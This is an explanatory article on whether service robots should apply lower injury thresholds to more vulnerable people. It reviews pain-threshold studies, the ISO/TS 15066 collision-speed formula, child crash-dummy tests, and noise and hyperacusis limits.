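# Inferring a person's vulnerability in order to apply a graded injury threshold

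## What is a graded injury threshold, and why would it depend on the person?

An injury threshold is the level of force, noise, light or distress above which an act counts as harming a person. Anyone who builds a robot or an AI system to work among people sets one, on purpose or by default, because any useful machine will eventually brush against someone, startle them or give them an unwelcome answer. A graded threshold is lower for people who are more easily harmed. To apply it, a system needs to know something about the person, but it may not have that information, and the person may not want it to.

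A service robot is a robot that works outside industry, for instance in homes, shops, care homes or on pavements. A wheeled one might carry supplies along the corridor of a health centre, chiming at corners and playing a recorded voice that asks people to step aside. Five people might come the other way: a maintenance worker in good health, a four-year-old girl, a woman in early pregnancy, a man of eighty with brittle bones, and a teenager who cannot bear sudden noise. The robot could misjudge the gap and nudge each of them with the same force, chiming as it does so.

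The worker swears and forgets it. The girl is so short that the edge that hit the worker's thigh hits her face. The woman is pregnant, though it does not show, and whether the nudge affects the pregnancy may depend on where it lands and whether she falls. The man may break a bone. The International Osteoporosis Foundation's *Fragility fractures* defines a fragility fracture as a break caused by an event that would not normally break a bone, typically a fall from standing height or less. The teenager hardly notices the contact, but the chime sends him out of the building with his hands over his ears.

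Each of the last four people has a vulnerability, a feature that makes a given contact, sound, light or remark more harmful to them than to most adults. These vulnerabilities can't be measured on a single scale. The teenager can withstand a nudge as well as the worker can, but is hurt by a chime that the old man may need if he is hard of hearing.

### Why "do not injure" needs a threshold

The first law of robotics, from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build such laws into machines because "they are in English". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) cites this remark to show how much has changed now that language models can work from rules in plain words. In *AutoRT* (2024), for example,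 a language model picked tasks for robots under a "robot constitution", a written list of rules whose foundational part draws on Asimov.

English is no longer the obstacle it was, but the word "harm" still doesn't specify a quantity. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) argues that engineers have to express harms as checkable requirements before a controller can keep a robot safe. Reading the rule as "cause no unwelcome effect" gives a requirement that is easy to check but useless. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) observe that a robot can trivially satisfy safety standards if its owner keeps it switched off. They also note that a person can get hurt by running into a robot that is standing still and behaving correctly. If every hurt counts as a violation, that robot breaks the rule just by being present.

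Public-health statisticians faced the same problem and put a threshold into their definition of injury. The CDC's *Injury*, an entry in the US public-health agency's glossary, describes an injury as a bodily lesion from energy that reaches the body in amounts or at rates beyond "the threshold of physiological tolerance". The definition does not specify whose tolerance. It also covers several kinds of energy, and the amount of energy alone does not determine how much something hurts. Zanella and colleagues point out that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but the needle causes sharp pain and the ball almost none. A usable threshold therefore has to specify a quantity, such as force, pressure or sound level, as well as a number.

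Standards for service robots are still some way from specifying every numerical limit. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) circulated for comment, defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk. This definition is sensible but leaves open which risks are unacceptable, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds little consensus on acceptable risk in public or domestic settings. ISO lists the revised standard as a final draft in the approval phase.

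### Discomfort, pain, injury and lasting harm

A designer setting a threshold has to choose which bad outcome it is meant to prevent. The mildest is discomfort, as when a worker dislikes having the robot so close. Pain comes next, and the pain threshold is the smallest load that a person reports as painful. Injury is damage to the body. Engineers describe its onset by an injury tolerance, the load that a body part can take before a specific injury, such as a fracture, becomes likely. Lasting harm remains after treatment, as when an old man never walks unaided again.

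For blunt contact with a healthy adult, these are roughly four points on a single scale, though this may not hold in other cases. Since pain begins at lower loads than even mild injury, Zanella and colleagues assume that a robot that stays under the pain threshold should also stay under the injury tolerance. This assumption is attractive because volunteers can report pain safely, whereas there is very little good data on the onset of mild injury in living people.

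This order does not always hold, though. Andersen (2021), in *This is not the end*, discusses the 2020 wording of the international definition of pain, which covers experiences that only resemble those of tissue damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists conditions, including chronic migraine, in which people feel pain without demonstrable damage. The teenager in the corridor may be in real pain while his ears are unharmed. The worry for the man of eighty is the reverse, that injury could come before pain. What he feels at the skin does not show how much his bones can bear, so a limit based on pain may protect him less well than it protects the worker.

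Distress is harder to place on a scale of injury. Research on care robots, such as *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), distinguishes physical safety from psychological safety, meaning the avoidance of stress and discomfort. ISO's 2024 draft also treats noise and mental stress as hazards alongside collisions. English criminal law sets a much higher threshold. In *Regina v Chan-Fook* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that bodily harm can include psychiatric injury but does not include fear, distress or panic as such. If a robot only frightened a four-year-old, its designer would count that as a failure, but it would not be bodily harm under that test.

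Prosecutors in England and Wales start from the level of injury, but they must also consider the victim's age and health when judging how serious it is. In the Crown Prosecution Service's guide to choosing a charge, *Offences against the Person, incorporating the Charging Standard*, grazes and minor bruising usually rank lowest, broken teeth or bones and cuts that need stitches rank higher, and life-changing injuries rank highest. The guide quotes the court in *Bollom* (2003), which held that the same injuries would be less serious on a six-foot adult in full health than on an elderly or unwell person or a very young child.

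A graded threshold has to allow for two effects. The same load can do more damage to some bodies than others, such as those with brittle bones. The ensuing damage can also matter more for some people, as with a bruise on a very young child. The court judged after the event, with the victim identified and the medical evidence available, an advantage the robot lacks.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold is one injury threshold for everyone, whoever they are. The difference from a graded one is easy to write down. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, measure how safe a contact is by a margin,

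ρ = 1 − F / F_max,

where F is the contact force and F_max the largest force that the situation permits. The margin is positive while the robot stays inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. With a single threshold, F_max does not change with the person. With a graded threshold it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nudge in the corridor has a force of 60 newtons, that the worker's limit is 100 and the old man's 50. For the worker the margin is 0.4. For the old man it is −0.2, and the same nudge is a violation. Designers can build similar margins for pressure or acceleration, and a designer could do the same for sound, where the person is already part of the definition: in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, Electropedia's *threshold of pain (in electroacoustics)* (1994) fixes that threshold "for a given listener".

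Factories have mostly managed with one threshold, and the force limits for industrial robots rest largely on pain reports from healthy adults. A single threshold is easier to defend in a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, as an ISO working draft puts it. According to the same draft, service robots meet people of "any age or ability". *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) adds that children and elderly people in public spaces may not know what risk a robot poses and may be unable to get out of its way. Most people in the corridor are also bystanders, who are near the robot without using it and have not agreed to anything.

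### Four ways to fit conduct to the person

The robot could infer a person's vulnerability, which means estimating it from sensor data or behaviour without being told. A camera might pick out the girl by her height and the old man by his walk. Designers can prepare for this by describing types of people in advance. *ARGOS* (2026), a method for generating robot safety requirements, has an entry for toddlers (one to three years old, 70 to 95 centimetres tall, with fingers that fit into a 5-millimetre gap) and another for people of 65 or over, with slower reactions and poorer balance. Engineers can use these entries to see which risks to consider, but a moving robot would still have to work out which entry applies to the person ahead. The four-year-old in the corridor is too old for the toddler entry.

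The machine could also rely on a declaration, which is a signal of vulnerability that the person, or someone acting for them, chooses to give. For example, the teenager might wear a badge that signals machines to keep quiet, or a parent might change a setting. This leaves the choice with the person, but it works only for people who know about their vulnerability and are willing to disclose it. The woman may not have told her own family yet. The old man may not know he has osteoporosis, since most people with the condition do not find out until a bone breaks, according to the Royal Osteoporosis Society's *NICE updates osteoporosis guidelines* (2026).

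A third possibility is to use context cues, which are features of a place or time that make vulnerable people likely to be present, such as a school at drop-off. A robot in a health centre could move slowly all day because of where it is, without assessing anyone individually. However, a robot in an office that relied on the same method would move too fast for a frail visitor.

The last option is to use a single threshold for everyone, set low enough to protect the most easily harmed person the robot might meet.

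These options can be combined. Pagliarani and colleagues consider a humanoid robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. They propose that its designers set separate limits for patients, visitors and staff, and that the robot use conservative limits whenever a person's group is uncertain. This is a graded threshold with a cautious single threshold as the fallback, and its effect depends largely on how often the robot has to use the fallback.

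### Counting the mistakes

Any system that sorts people by vulnerability makes two kinds of mistake. In a miss, it treats a vulnerable person as not vulnerable, and in a false alarm it does the reverse. A miss exposes the old man to a nudge that is suitable for the worker. A false alarm usually wastes time, but it can also hurt someone's dignity, as when a robot is conspicuously cautious around a woman it has misclassified as pregnant.

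Suppose that 100 people pass the robot in a morning and that 10 of them are vulnerable to contact. The base rate, the share of vulnerable people among those the system meets, is 10%. The robot's detector recognises 8 of the 10 and misses 2, so its sensitivity, the share of vulnerable people it recognises, is 80%. It correctly classifies 81 of the other 90 people as not vulnerable, so its specificity is 90%. It wrongly flags the remaining 9 as vulnerable, and these errors are called false alarms.

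The same detector behaves quite differently in other buildings. All the figures here are invented.

| Place | People met | Vulnerable | Recognised | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health centre | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Nursery school | 100 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Office block | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 |

In the office block, the robot slows down for 107 people, of whom only 8 need it. In the nursery school, nearly everyone it slows down for needs it, but 10 of the 55 people it treats as sturdy are not, compared with 2 of 83 in the health centre. A detector that worked well in one building may therefore be a poor guide to when a robot can safely speed up in another. Engineers can usually make a detector flag people more readily, which reduces misses but adds false alarms, or less readily, which does the opposite. They normally need a better detector to reduce both.

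### The dilemma

A single threshold that suits the worker lets the robot deliver its boxes, but the robot may break the old man's hip. Setting the threshold for the old man would make the robot creep past everyone, including the many people who would never have noticed a firmer nudge. Pagliarani and colleagues count excessive caution as a failure too, because a robot that keeps halting or withdrawing cannot do much with or for people. An average limit would still be too loose for the person most likely to get hurt. It is also not always clear which behavior is gentlest, since silencing the robot spares the teenager but surprises the man who relied on the chime.

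Grading avoids that waste, and it seems fairer to the old man, who gets protection that fits him. But it requires a robot to judge the bodies and minds of passers-by, for example from a woman's abdomen or an old man's gait. Many people consider such matters private, and the robot will sometimes be wrong. Even when it judges correctly, it still needs a limit that holds for that kind of person. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of contact near a premature infant's head or airway, which would need evidence specific to that vulnerability.

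Good mechanical design helps both the worker and the old man, because a light robot with padding and rounded edges hits everyone less hard, whether or not its sensors detect them. Even with these simple precautions, a conflict remains over how much force to allow, and its size depends on how far apart people's tolerances are. If the old man could take nine-tenths of the force the worker can, one limit would serve them both and the robot would lose very little speed. If he could take only a tenth, a single limit that protected him would leave the robot with hardly any force to work with.

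## How much do safe contact forces differ between people?

Healthy adults of working age differ by a factor of about three in how much force they can take before contact starts to hurt. There are far fewer measurements for people outside that group. For the girl and the old man in the corridor, there are crash tests with dummies and a few studies on pain in later life. No one seems to have set a force limit for the pregnant woman.

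### A hundred volunteers in Mainz

In a project that ended in October 2014, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a plunger against 100 healthy adults, aged 18 to 66, and recorded the force at which pressure turned into pain. They tested 29 places on the body, in three rounds, using a plunger with a rounded square face 14 millimetres across. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the force rose by only 2 to 5 newtons a second, so each volunteer had time to notice the change from pressure to pain and press a button. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, funded the work and summarises the results in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*.

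The median volunteer felt pain at 15 newtons on the chewing muscle, where the tenth percentile was 9 newtons and the ninetieth was 26. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons and the same percentiles were 35 and 102. At both places, the ninetieth percentile was nearly three times the tenth. The median for the finger was about four times the median for the jaw. Robot engineers set separate limits for the hand and the face because of differences like this, but they apply the same limit to people who differ almost as much from one another.

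Men had higher pain thresholds than women, and metal workers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers, while age made little difference. The researchers counted 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concludes that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping and squeezing healthy people, but warns that the results do not readily apply to sick people.

Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, ran a similar test on 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50, at 15 places on the body. Thresholds again varied widely between individuals. Men under 30 had lower thresholds than the older men at every place, by 3% to about a third. This is an odd result if pain is meant to stand in for fragility, since few people would expect a man of 25 to need gentler handling than a man of 45.

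### How the measurements became a standard

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, lists a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. The pressure limits for clamping are set at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds recorded from healthy volunteers in Mainz, so about three in four of those volunteers would feel some pain at the limit.

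The other limits on the list rest on weaker evidence. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe most of the limits in the first edition as provisional, because no complete set of verified limits existed when ISO published it. Their own project, led by the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg, aimed to produce the missing limits by striking volunteers with a pendulum as well as squeezing them. Among 20 volunteers in the institute's tests, a blunt blow to the breastbone began to hurt at about 91 newtons on average. A limit set at the 75th percentile would be about 110 newtons, whereas ISO/TS 15066 permits 280 newtons for a brief blow to the chest.

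Doctors first screened the Magdeburg volunteers for conditions that might put them at risk or distort the results. They also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, since a blow there could disturb nerves that control vital functions and make the volunteer faint. Such precautions are sensible, but they prevent researchers from measuring the limit in the people who most need a lower one.

None of this has changed the official limits yet. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried them over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications. The German standards body DIN, in its project entry *Collaborative Safety*, gives June 2025 as the start of work on a successor devoted to biomechanical thresholds. The German insurers have submitted the newer impact data to the relevant committees, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*.

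The ISO specification does not cover a robot in a health centre, because it applies only to industrial robots, though ISO states that its principles may be useful elsewhere. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for factories, also excludes household and service robots. It does ask manufacturers to supply information on assessing possible contacts in light of "the operator's state of health", which an employer can act on because the employer knows who works at the machine. The listed limits are still the same for everybody, and *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) counts it as a shortcoming for care robots that these limits do not vary with context.

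### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot has little control over the force of an accidental collision with a person, but it can control its speed beforehand, so engineers need to convert a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation behind ISO/TS 15066, which treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass mR and arrives at speed v, the body part has mass mH and is at rest, and the spring, of stiffness k, represents the flesh that gives way.

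The spring is shortest at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that shared speed is

v* = mR v / (mR + mH).

At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference works out as

½ mR v² − ½ (mR + mH) v*² = ½ m v², where m = mR mH / (mR + mH).

The quantity m is the reduced mass of the pair, and it is always smaller than either mass alone. The missing energy is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / 2k, so setting the two energies equal gives

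v = F / √(k m).

If F is the largest force that the body part may receive, v is the fastest that the robot may travel when it hits.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest: a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The specification permits at least twice the force when a contact lasts less than half a second, so the force limit F is 280 newtons. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms, the reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kilograms. The permitted speed is then 280 / √(25,000 × 10.9), or about 0.54 metres per second, which is well under half of normal walking pace.

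### What the formula does to a child

A small child's chest has much less mass behind it than an adult's. If we assume 8 kilograms instead of 40 and change nothing else, the reduced mass falls to 5.2 kilograms and the formula lets the robot hit the child faster than the adult, at about 0.78 metres per second.

The physics is correct, since a light body moves away more easily and less of the robot's energy goes into squeezing the flesh. The error is in the force limit, which is still an adult's and has to be lowered separately. If F is also halved, to 140 newtons, the permitted speed falls to about 0.39 metres per second, though the halving is a guess. The child's limit would have to fall from 280 to about 194 newtons just to bring the robot back to the speed permitted for the adult, and further if the child's chest is softer than the adult's.

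The way the calculation treats recoil also matters for small or frail people. At the moment of greatest compression, the adult in the example is moving backwards at about 0.15 metres per second, while the child, hit at the permitted 0.78 metres per second, is moving backwards at about 0.5. In the spring model, this movement reduces the load on the ribs, but the model doesn't include what happens to a four-year-old who suddenly starts moving backwards.

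A trapped person also can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a clamped body part as if its mass were infinite, so that only the robot's mass counts. With the 140-newton limit for lasting contact, the 15-kilogram robot may then approach at only 0.23 metres per second, whether the person against the wall is a child or an adult. A cautious designer could use this speed as a single threshold for narrow corridors. That would remove the perverse result that the robot may move faster near lighter people, though the force limit would still be an adult's.

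### Crash tests with a child and an adult dummy

In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard drove Qolo, a mobility device for people who can't use their legs, into dummies at a car-testing centre in Switzerland. The device weighed 60 kilograms empty, similar to a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kilograms with an adult dummy on board. The child dummy represented a three-year-old of 15 kilograms, and the adult dummy an average American man of 81.5 kilograms. The researchers ran 14 collisions with the child dummy, at the head, chest and lower legs, and five with the adult dummy's lower leg, where a machine of this height would normally hit a grown man.

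They tested three main speeds. The slowest, 1.0 metres per second, is like a slow robot hitting someone who is standing still. The fastest, 3.1 metres per second, is like a head-on collision between a moving robot and a walking pedestrian. The table gives their estimated probabilities of injury from the blow itself. "Serious" means level 3 on the scale that car-safety engineers use, and "moderate" means level 2, such as a broken shin.

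| Speed at impact | Child's head, 133 kg machine (serious) | Child's chest, 60 kg machine (serious) | Child's chest, 133 kg machine (serious) | Adult's shin, 133 kg machine (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | 14.0% | 32.4% | 50.8% | 33.2% (highest of three runs) |

Doubling the speed from 1.5 to 3.1 affects the child far more than doubling the machine's weight. At the top speed, the risk of head injury is nearly three times the 5% that the car industry accepts. The blow to the head also stretched the dummy's neck with a force of about 1.4 kilonewtons, not far below the 1.55 kilonewtons that the researchers associate with a 20% chance of serious neck injury.

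These percentages are less precise than they look. When the heavy chest impact was repeated at a slightly higher speed, 3.2 metres per second, the result was 40% instead of 51%. There is also little direct evidence on how children's bodies fail, so the researchers scaled adult injury data down to the size of the child. They had no accepted way to convert force on a child's shin into risk, so they reported only the forces, which reached 2.2 kilonewtons.

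The measured forces agree well with the simple spring formula. For the 60-kilogram machine, with the assumed 8 kilograms for the child and the adult value for chest stiffness, the formula predicts peaks of about 420, 630 and 1,300 newtons at the three speeds. The sensors recorded 361, 599 and 1,258. A dummy only approximates a child, and this type has an overly stiff chest, but the agreement suggests that engineers can already predict the load on a small body fairly well, even though they lack an injury threshold to compare it with.

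At 1.0 metres per second, the robot struck the child's head with 810 newtons, more than six times the pain-based limit of 130 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 sets for an adult's forehead. Yet by the crash-test standard, the chance of serious injury is close to zero. A designer who wants only to prevent serious injury to children would therefore allow the same robot a much higher top speed than one who wants to avoid causing them pain.

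### The fall afterwards

Every collision knocked the dummy over, and hitting the ground did more damage than hitting the machine. Paez-Granados and Billard estimated a better than even chance of serious head injury from the landing in 7 of the 14 trials with the child dummy, and in one of the three adult dummy falls they measured.

Slowing down did little to reduce the risk of head injury from falling. In the four child trials at 1.0 metres per second, where the blow itself was nearly harmless, the estimated chance of serious head injury from the fall ranged from 38% to 62%. The adult dummy's fall at the lowest speed was almost harmless and its worst was at the middle speed, so much depends on how the body lands. When the dummy folded and its shoulders hit the floor first, the head usually avoided serious injury.

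Dummies make falls look more likely than they are, because a dummy can't take a step back or put out a hand. A healthy young person who sees the robot coming may well keep their balance, but the researchers point out that an older person with limited mobility may not. The old man in the corridor differs most from the maintenance worker in this ability to stay upright. The 2017 DGUV guide says that a robot must not knock the operator over, but an engineer can't work out from any list of pain thresholds what push would knock over a man of eighty, because that depends more on his balance than on his skin or even his bones.

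### A child who runs into a slow robot

In the same work, Paez-Granados and Billard used a computer model fitted to the head impacts and found that a young child could suffer a concussion from a robot moving at just 0.15 metres per second. But the real head impacts, at 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, produced very low injury scores.

Most of the conflict disappears once the pedestrian's speed is included. The model's figure of 0.15 metres per second is the speed of the robot alone. The pedestrian is moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so the two collide at 1.65 metres per second. At that speed the predicted acceleration of the head passes 62 g, which the researchers take as the threshold for concussion in young people. In the physical test at 1.5 metres per second, the dummy's head reached 61.6 g, just under that threshold. The paper's figure of 1.41 metres per second for a 5% risk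 of skull fracture needs the same correction, which gives a collision speed of about 3 metres per second.

The low injury scores don't rule out concussion either. They come from a measure meant for skull fractures and serious brain injury, and a concussion can happen well below that level. The concussion threshold also has a wide spread, with a standard deviation of 29 g, so some children might suffer a concussion at 1.0 metres per second, where the dummy's head reached 30 g.

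Nearly all the speed in this scenario comes from the child, so stopping the robot completely would reduce the collision speed only from 1.65 to 1.5. A graded threshold that slows the robot near children therefore helps when the robot runs into a child, but does very little when a child runs into the robot.

### Padding, weight and labels

A softer surface helps in both cases. In simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard, replacing the test bumper's hard nylon with a more flexible plastic reduced the injury measure by 29%. Playground rubber cut peak head acceleration by up to 82% and the main head-injury score by up to 93%. Carbon fibre, which is stiffer than nylon, was about 15% worse. The researchers checked their model only against impacts with nylon, though they report that it matches earlier work on other materials.

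Pressure alone can be a misleading measure of the risk from a padded robot. Padding lowers the pressure on the skin by spreading the contact over a larger area, but according to the DGUV guide, a large soft impact can still overload deeper tissue. Behrens and Pliske let the permitted force rise with contact area and then level off, so a robot that is already broad and soft gets no further allowance for being broader.

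In the simulations, making the robot lighter reduced the risk substantially only when it weighed under 10 kilograms, which rules out most machines that carry supplies. A 20-kilogram robot still produced 94% of the head acceleration that a 200-kilogram one did. A young child's head weighs about 2.7 kilograms, and once the robot is several times heavier than that, their reduced mass, and therefore the acceleration, depends mostly on the mass of the head.

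Paez-Granados and Billard give lower speeds near vulnerable people priority over the choice of material. They propose that automated systems identify such people by labelling individuals by age or gender, within data-privacy guidelines. Their evidence for singling out small children is fairly strong, since a child's head and chest are at bumper height, unlike an adult's. Their evidence for gender is much weaker, because they had no female dummy with the necessary sensors and the difference they report comes from a formula for shin-bone strength.

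### Why pain is a poor guide to injury in old age

By that formula, women under 40 are 1.68 times as likely as men of the same age to break a shin under the same load. People over 70 face a higher risk than younger people of their own sex, by a factor of 1.68 for men and 1.89 for women. The underlying figures are unreliable because the supplement reports them inconsistently. For the hardest adult impact, its text gives the chance of fracture from compression as 3.1% for men over 70 and 5.5% for women over 70, while its table gives 1.9% and 6.6%. By the table's figures, men over 70 would have no higher risk than young men, but older women have a higher risk than younger women in both the text and the table.

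On the whole, pain thresholds don't fall with age as they would if pain tracked injury. Two recent studies, *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* and *Reference Values of Joint‐Specific Pressure Pain Thresholds in Healthy Male Individuals*, found no difference between younger and older adults at the breastbone, which matters for the chest limit. The second study, which covered only men, also found no difference at the forehead, knee or ankle, and at the elbow the men over 50 could take more pressure before it hurt than those under 30.

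Studies of the arms and upper body also tend to find higher thresholds in older people. Older participants had higher thresholds at the finger, wrist and shoulder in *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity*. In *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values*, people in their early twenties were more sensitive at the neck than people aged 50 to 70, and about equally sensitive at the leg and wrist. El-Tumi, Johnson and Tashani (2018) pressed on the base of the thumb in 56 healthy adults for *An Experimental Investigation of the Effect of Age and Sex/Gender on Pain*. The average threshold was 367 kilopascals at ages 20 to 25 and 787 at ages 50 to 55, but each age group had only eight people, so the figures for any one age are unreliable.

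There are exceptions. In *Sex and age differences*, older adults were about 20% more sensitive at the heel but about 18% less sensitive at the base of the spine. El-Tumi and colleagues cite their own earlier review, which tentatively found lower thresholds for pressure pain in old age, and another review from the same year, which found older people less sensitive to mild pain. Few of these volunteers were over 80 and many had to be healthy to take part, so the results don't establish that sensitivity to pain always falls with age. But they also don't show a steady fall in the pain threshold that an engineer could use as a measure of weakening bone.

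*Pain thresholds in elderly individuals* reports on 230 people aged 60 to 96, nearly half of whom had chronic pain. Pressure became painful at a force about 18% lower for those with chronic pain than for the others, and about 30% lower for women than for men. So a limit based on pain would be stricter for older women, which is appropriate because they also have weaker bones. But it would also be stricter for a man with chronic pain and strong bones than for a man with osteoporosis and no pain, even though the second man's bones break more easily.

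In practice, these differences may not matter very much for a direct bump. The lower-leg limit in ISO/TS 15066 is 130 newtons, or 260 for a brief contact, and the mildest shin impact in the crash tests was about 850. A robot that stays within the pain limit probably stays well below the force that breaks an old man's shin. Ageing reduces this wide margin somewhat, without anyone feeling it. But a push too gentle to hurt may still make an unsteady person fall.

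### Blows to the abdomen in pregnancy

ISO/TS 15066 has one set of values for the abdomen: a force limit of 110 newtons, a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. With the limit doubled for a brief contact, the 15-kilogram robot may hit an abdomen at 0.67 metres per second, compared with 0.54 for the chest. The permitted speed is higher because the belly is softer and can absorb more energy before the force reaches the limit. It absorbs that energy by compressing, and at the permitted speed the spring in the model shortens by 22 millimetres, about twice as far as for the chest.

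For most people this cushioning is harmless, but in late pregnancy the tissue that gives way includes the womb. Doctors know from car crashes and falls that a blow to the abdomen can tear the placenta away from the wall of the womb, sometimes without seriously injuring the mother. In the first three months the womb lies low in the pelvis, where bone shields it. So the woman in the corridor is probably at less risk from the nudge itself than she would be at eight months, when a robot could more easily see that she was pregnant.

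Nobody seems to know the force at which a robot's nudge becomes dangerous during pregnancy. No ethics committee would let researchers find out by pressing harder and harder on pregnant volunteers, and even El-Tumi and colleagues, who pressed only on the hand, asked pregnant women not to take part. Paez-Granados and Billard note that a pregnant woman's belly is level with the body of many robots, but they had no pregnant dummy to test. A pain threshold might also be the wrong measure, since the mother feels the pressure on her skin and muscles, while the damage may come from stretching deeper inside.

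Even in late 2026, there appear to be no published contact-force limits for robots that cover children, pregnant women or frail older adults. Recent work on older people has measured the pressure that causes pain, but not the pressure that causes injury. Pagliarani and colleagues say that tolerance limits usually come from controlled impacts and slow compression tests, and stress that the results hold under the test conditions. For these groups, the realistic substitutes for such tests are dummies, computer models and records of real accidents. Until someone derives limits from these, an engineer who wants a graded threshold for contact has to choose the reduction by judgement, as with the halved force for the child's chest.

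## How much do tolerances for noise, light and harsh words differ?

Regulators and standards bodies have set some noise and light limits with more sensitive people in mind, but nobody seems to have done this for contact with robots. Harsh words have no comparable limit because there is no agreed way to measure the harm.

### Sound level and dose

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic, so every extra 10 dB multiplies the energy of a sound by ten, and every extra 3 dB roughly doubles it. Damage to hearing builds up with the energy that reaches the ear over time, so experts combine level and duration into a dose. *Encouraging Hearing Loss Prevention in Music Listeners Using Personalized Technology* reports that NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, recommends that workers be exposed to no more than 85 dB for eight hours, with the permitted time halved for every extra 3 dB. At 100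 dB, a worker reaches the limit in 15 minutes.

This limit doesn't protect every worker. *Noise Producing Toys and the Efficacy of Product Standard Criteria* cites a description of it as a trade-off between practicality and protection. The paper also cites an estimate that 4% to 8% of people would lose some hearing after 40 working years at that dose. The legal limit in US workplaces is higher, at 90 dB, and *Environmental Noise Pollution in the United States* puts the excess risk of hearing impairment at that level at up to 25%.

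The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have a separate standard for phones and music players. WHO's *Safe listening devices and systems* allows adults 80 dB for 40 hours a week and children 75 dB for the same time. The table compares the sound energy each limit allows in a week, assuming that workers do five eight-hour days.

| Limit | Level | Hours a week | Energy, relative to the child's allowance |
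|---|---|---|---|
| US workplaces, legal limit | 90 dB | 40 | 32 |
| US workers, NIOSH recommendation | 85 dB | 40 | 10 |
| Personal audio, adults | 80 dB | 40 | 3.2 |
| Personal audio, children | 75 dB | 40 | 1 |
| US public, environmental agency's recommendation | 70 dB | 168 | 1.3 |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from how much hearing loss each organization was prepared to accept, so the rows don't show that a child's ear is ten times as fragile as a worker's. The last row applies to the whole public, including adults, and is nearly as strict as the child's allowance. The child's setting is still a graded threshold in the sense used here, although the user chooses the mode and the device doesn't guess anyone's age. A parent can lock the volume with a password.

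A robot in a corridor is unlikely to damage anyone's hearing. A child could hear a one-second chime at 80 dB about 45,000 times before using up the weekly noise allowance. A weekly dose is the wrong measure for the teenager who runs out of the building, because he is reacting to discomfort, which begins with the first chime.

### When ordinary sounds hurt

People with hyperacusis find ordinary sounds too loud or even painful. Estimates of its prevalence range from 2% to about 17% of the population, depending on the definition. To measure it, audiologists play louder and louder tones until the person doesn't want to hear the next one. They record the result in dB HL, a scale whose zero is the faintest tone that people with normal hearing can typically hear, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the limits in the table.

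Sheldrake, Diehl and Schaette (2015), in *Audiometric Characteristics of Hyperacusis Patients*, analysed the records of 381 patients at a London clinic. The average patient found tones uncomfortable at about 85 dB HL, compared with 101 to 104 for a reference group of 55 people with normal hearing. A few patients stopped the test at around 30 dB HL, roughly the level of a whisper, while a few others felt no discomfort even at the equipment's maximum level.

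Discomfort levels varied widely even within the reference group, with a standard deviation of about 12 dB. If they follow a bell curve, the ninetieth percentile is about 31 dB above the tenth, or about 35 times the sound pressure. In the Mainz experiments on contact force, the same two percentiles differed by a factor of about three. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the ear compresses large differences in pressure. But by the common rule of thumb that a 10 dB increase sounds twice as loud, the spread in loudness is still more than eightfold.

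Some of that spread may come from the test itself, since Sheldrake and colleagues note that results depend on the instructions and perhaps on how much the patient trusts the clinician. The patients' results also overlapped heavily with those of the reference group. A cut-off high enough to catch 90% of the patients would have labelled 39% to 60% of that group as having hyperacusis, depending on the pitch of the tone.

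Other clinics report quite different gaps between patients and controls. Patients in *Hyperacusis Assessment Questionnaire* averaged 72 to 76 dB HL, but in *Combined evaluation of audiology examination and self-reported symptoms in patients with hyperacusis* the patients were only 1 to 6 dB below the controls. *Hyperacusis in Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Danesh, Howery and colleagues, 2021) cites the lowest average, 64 dB HL, among 34 children and adolescents who had sought help for hyperacusis or for tinnitus (ringing in the ears). That figure is somewhat lower because it uses each patient's more sensitive ear, but an 80 dB chime would probably be too loud for most of them.

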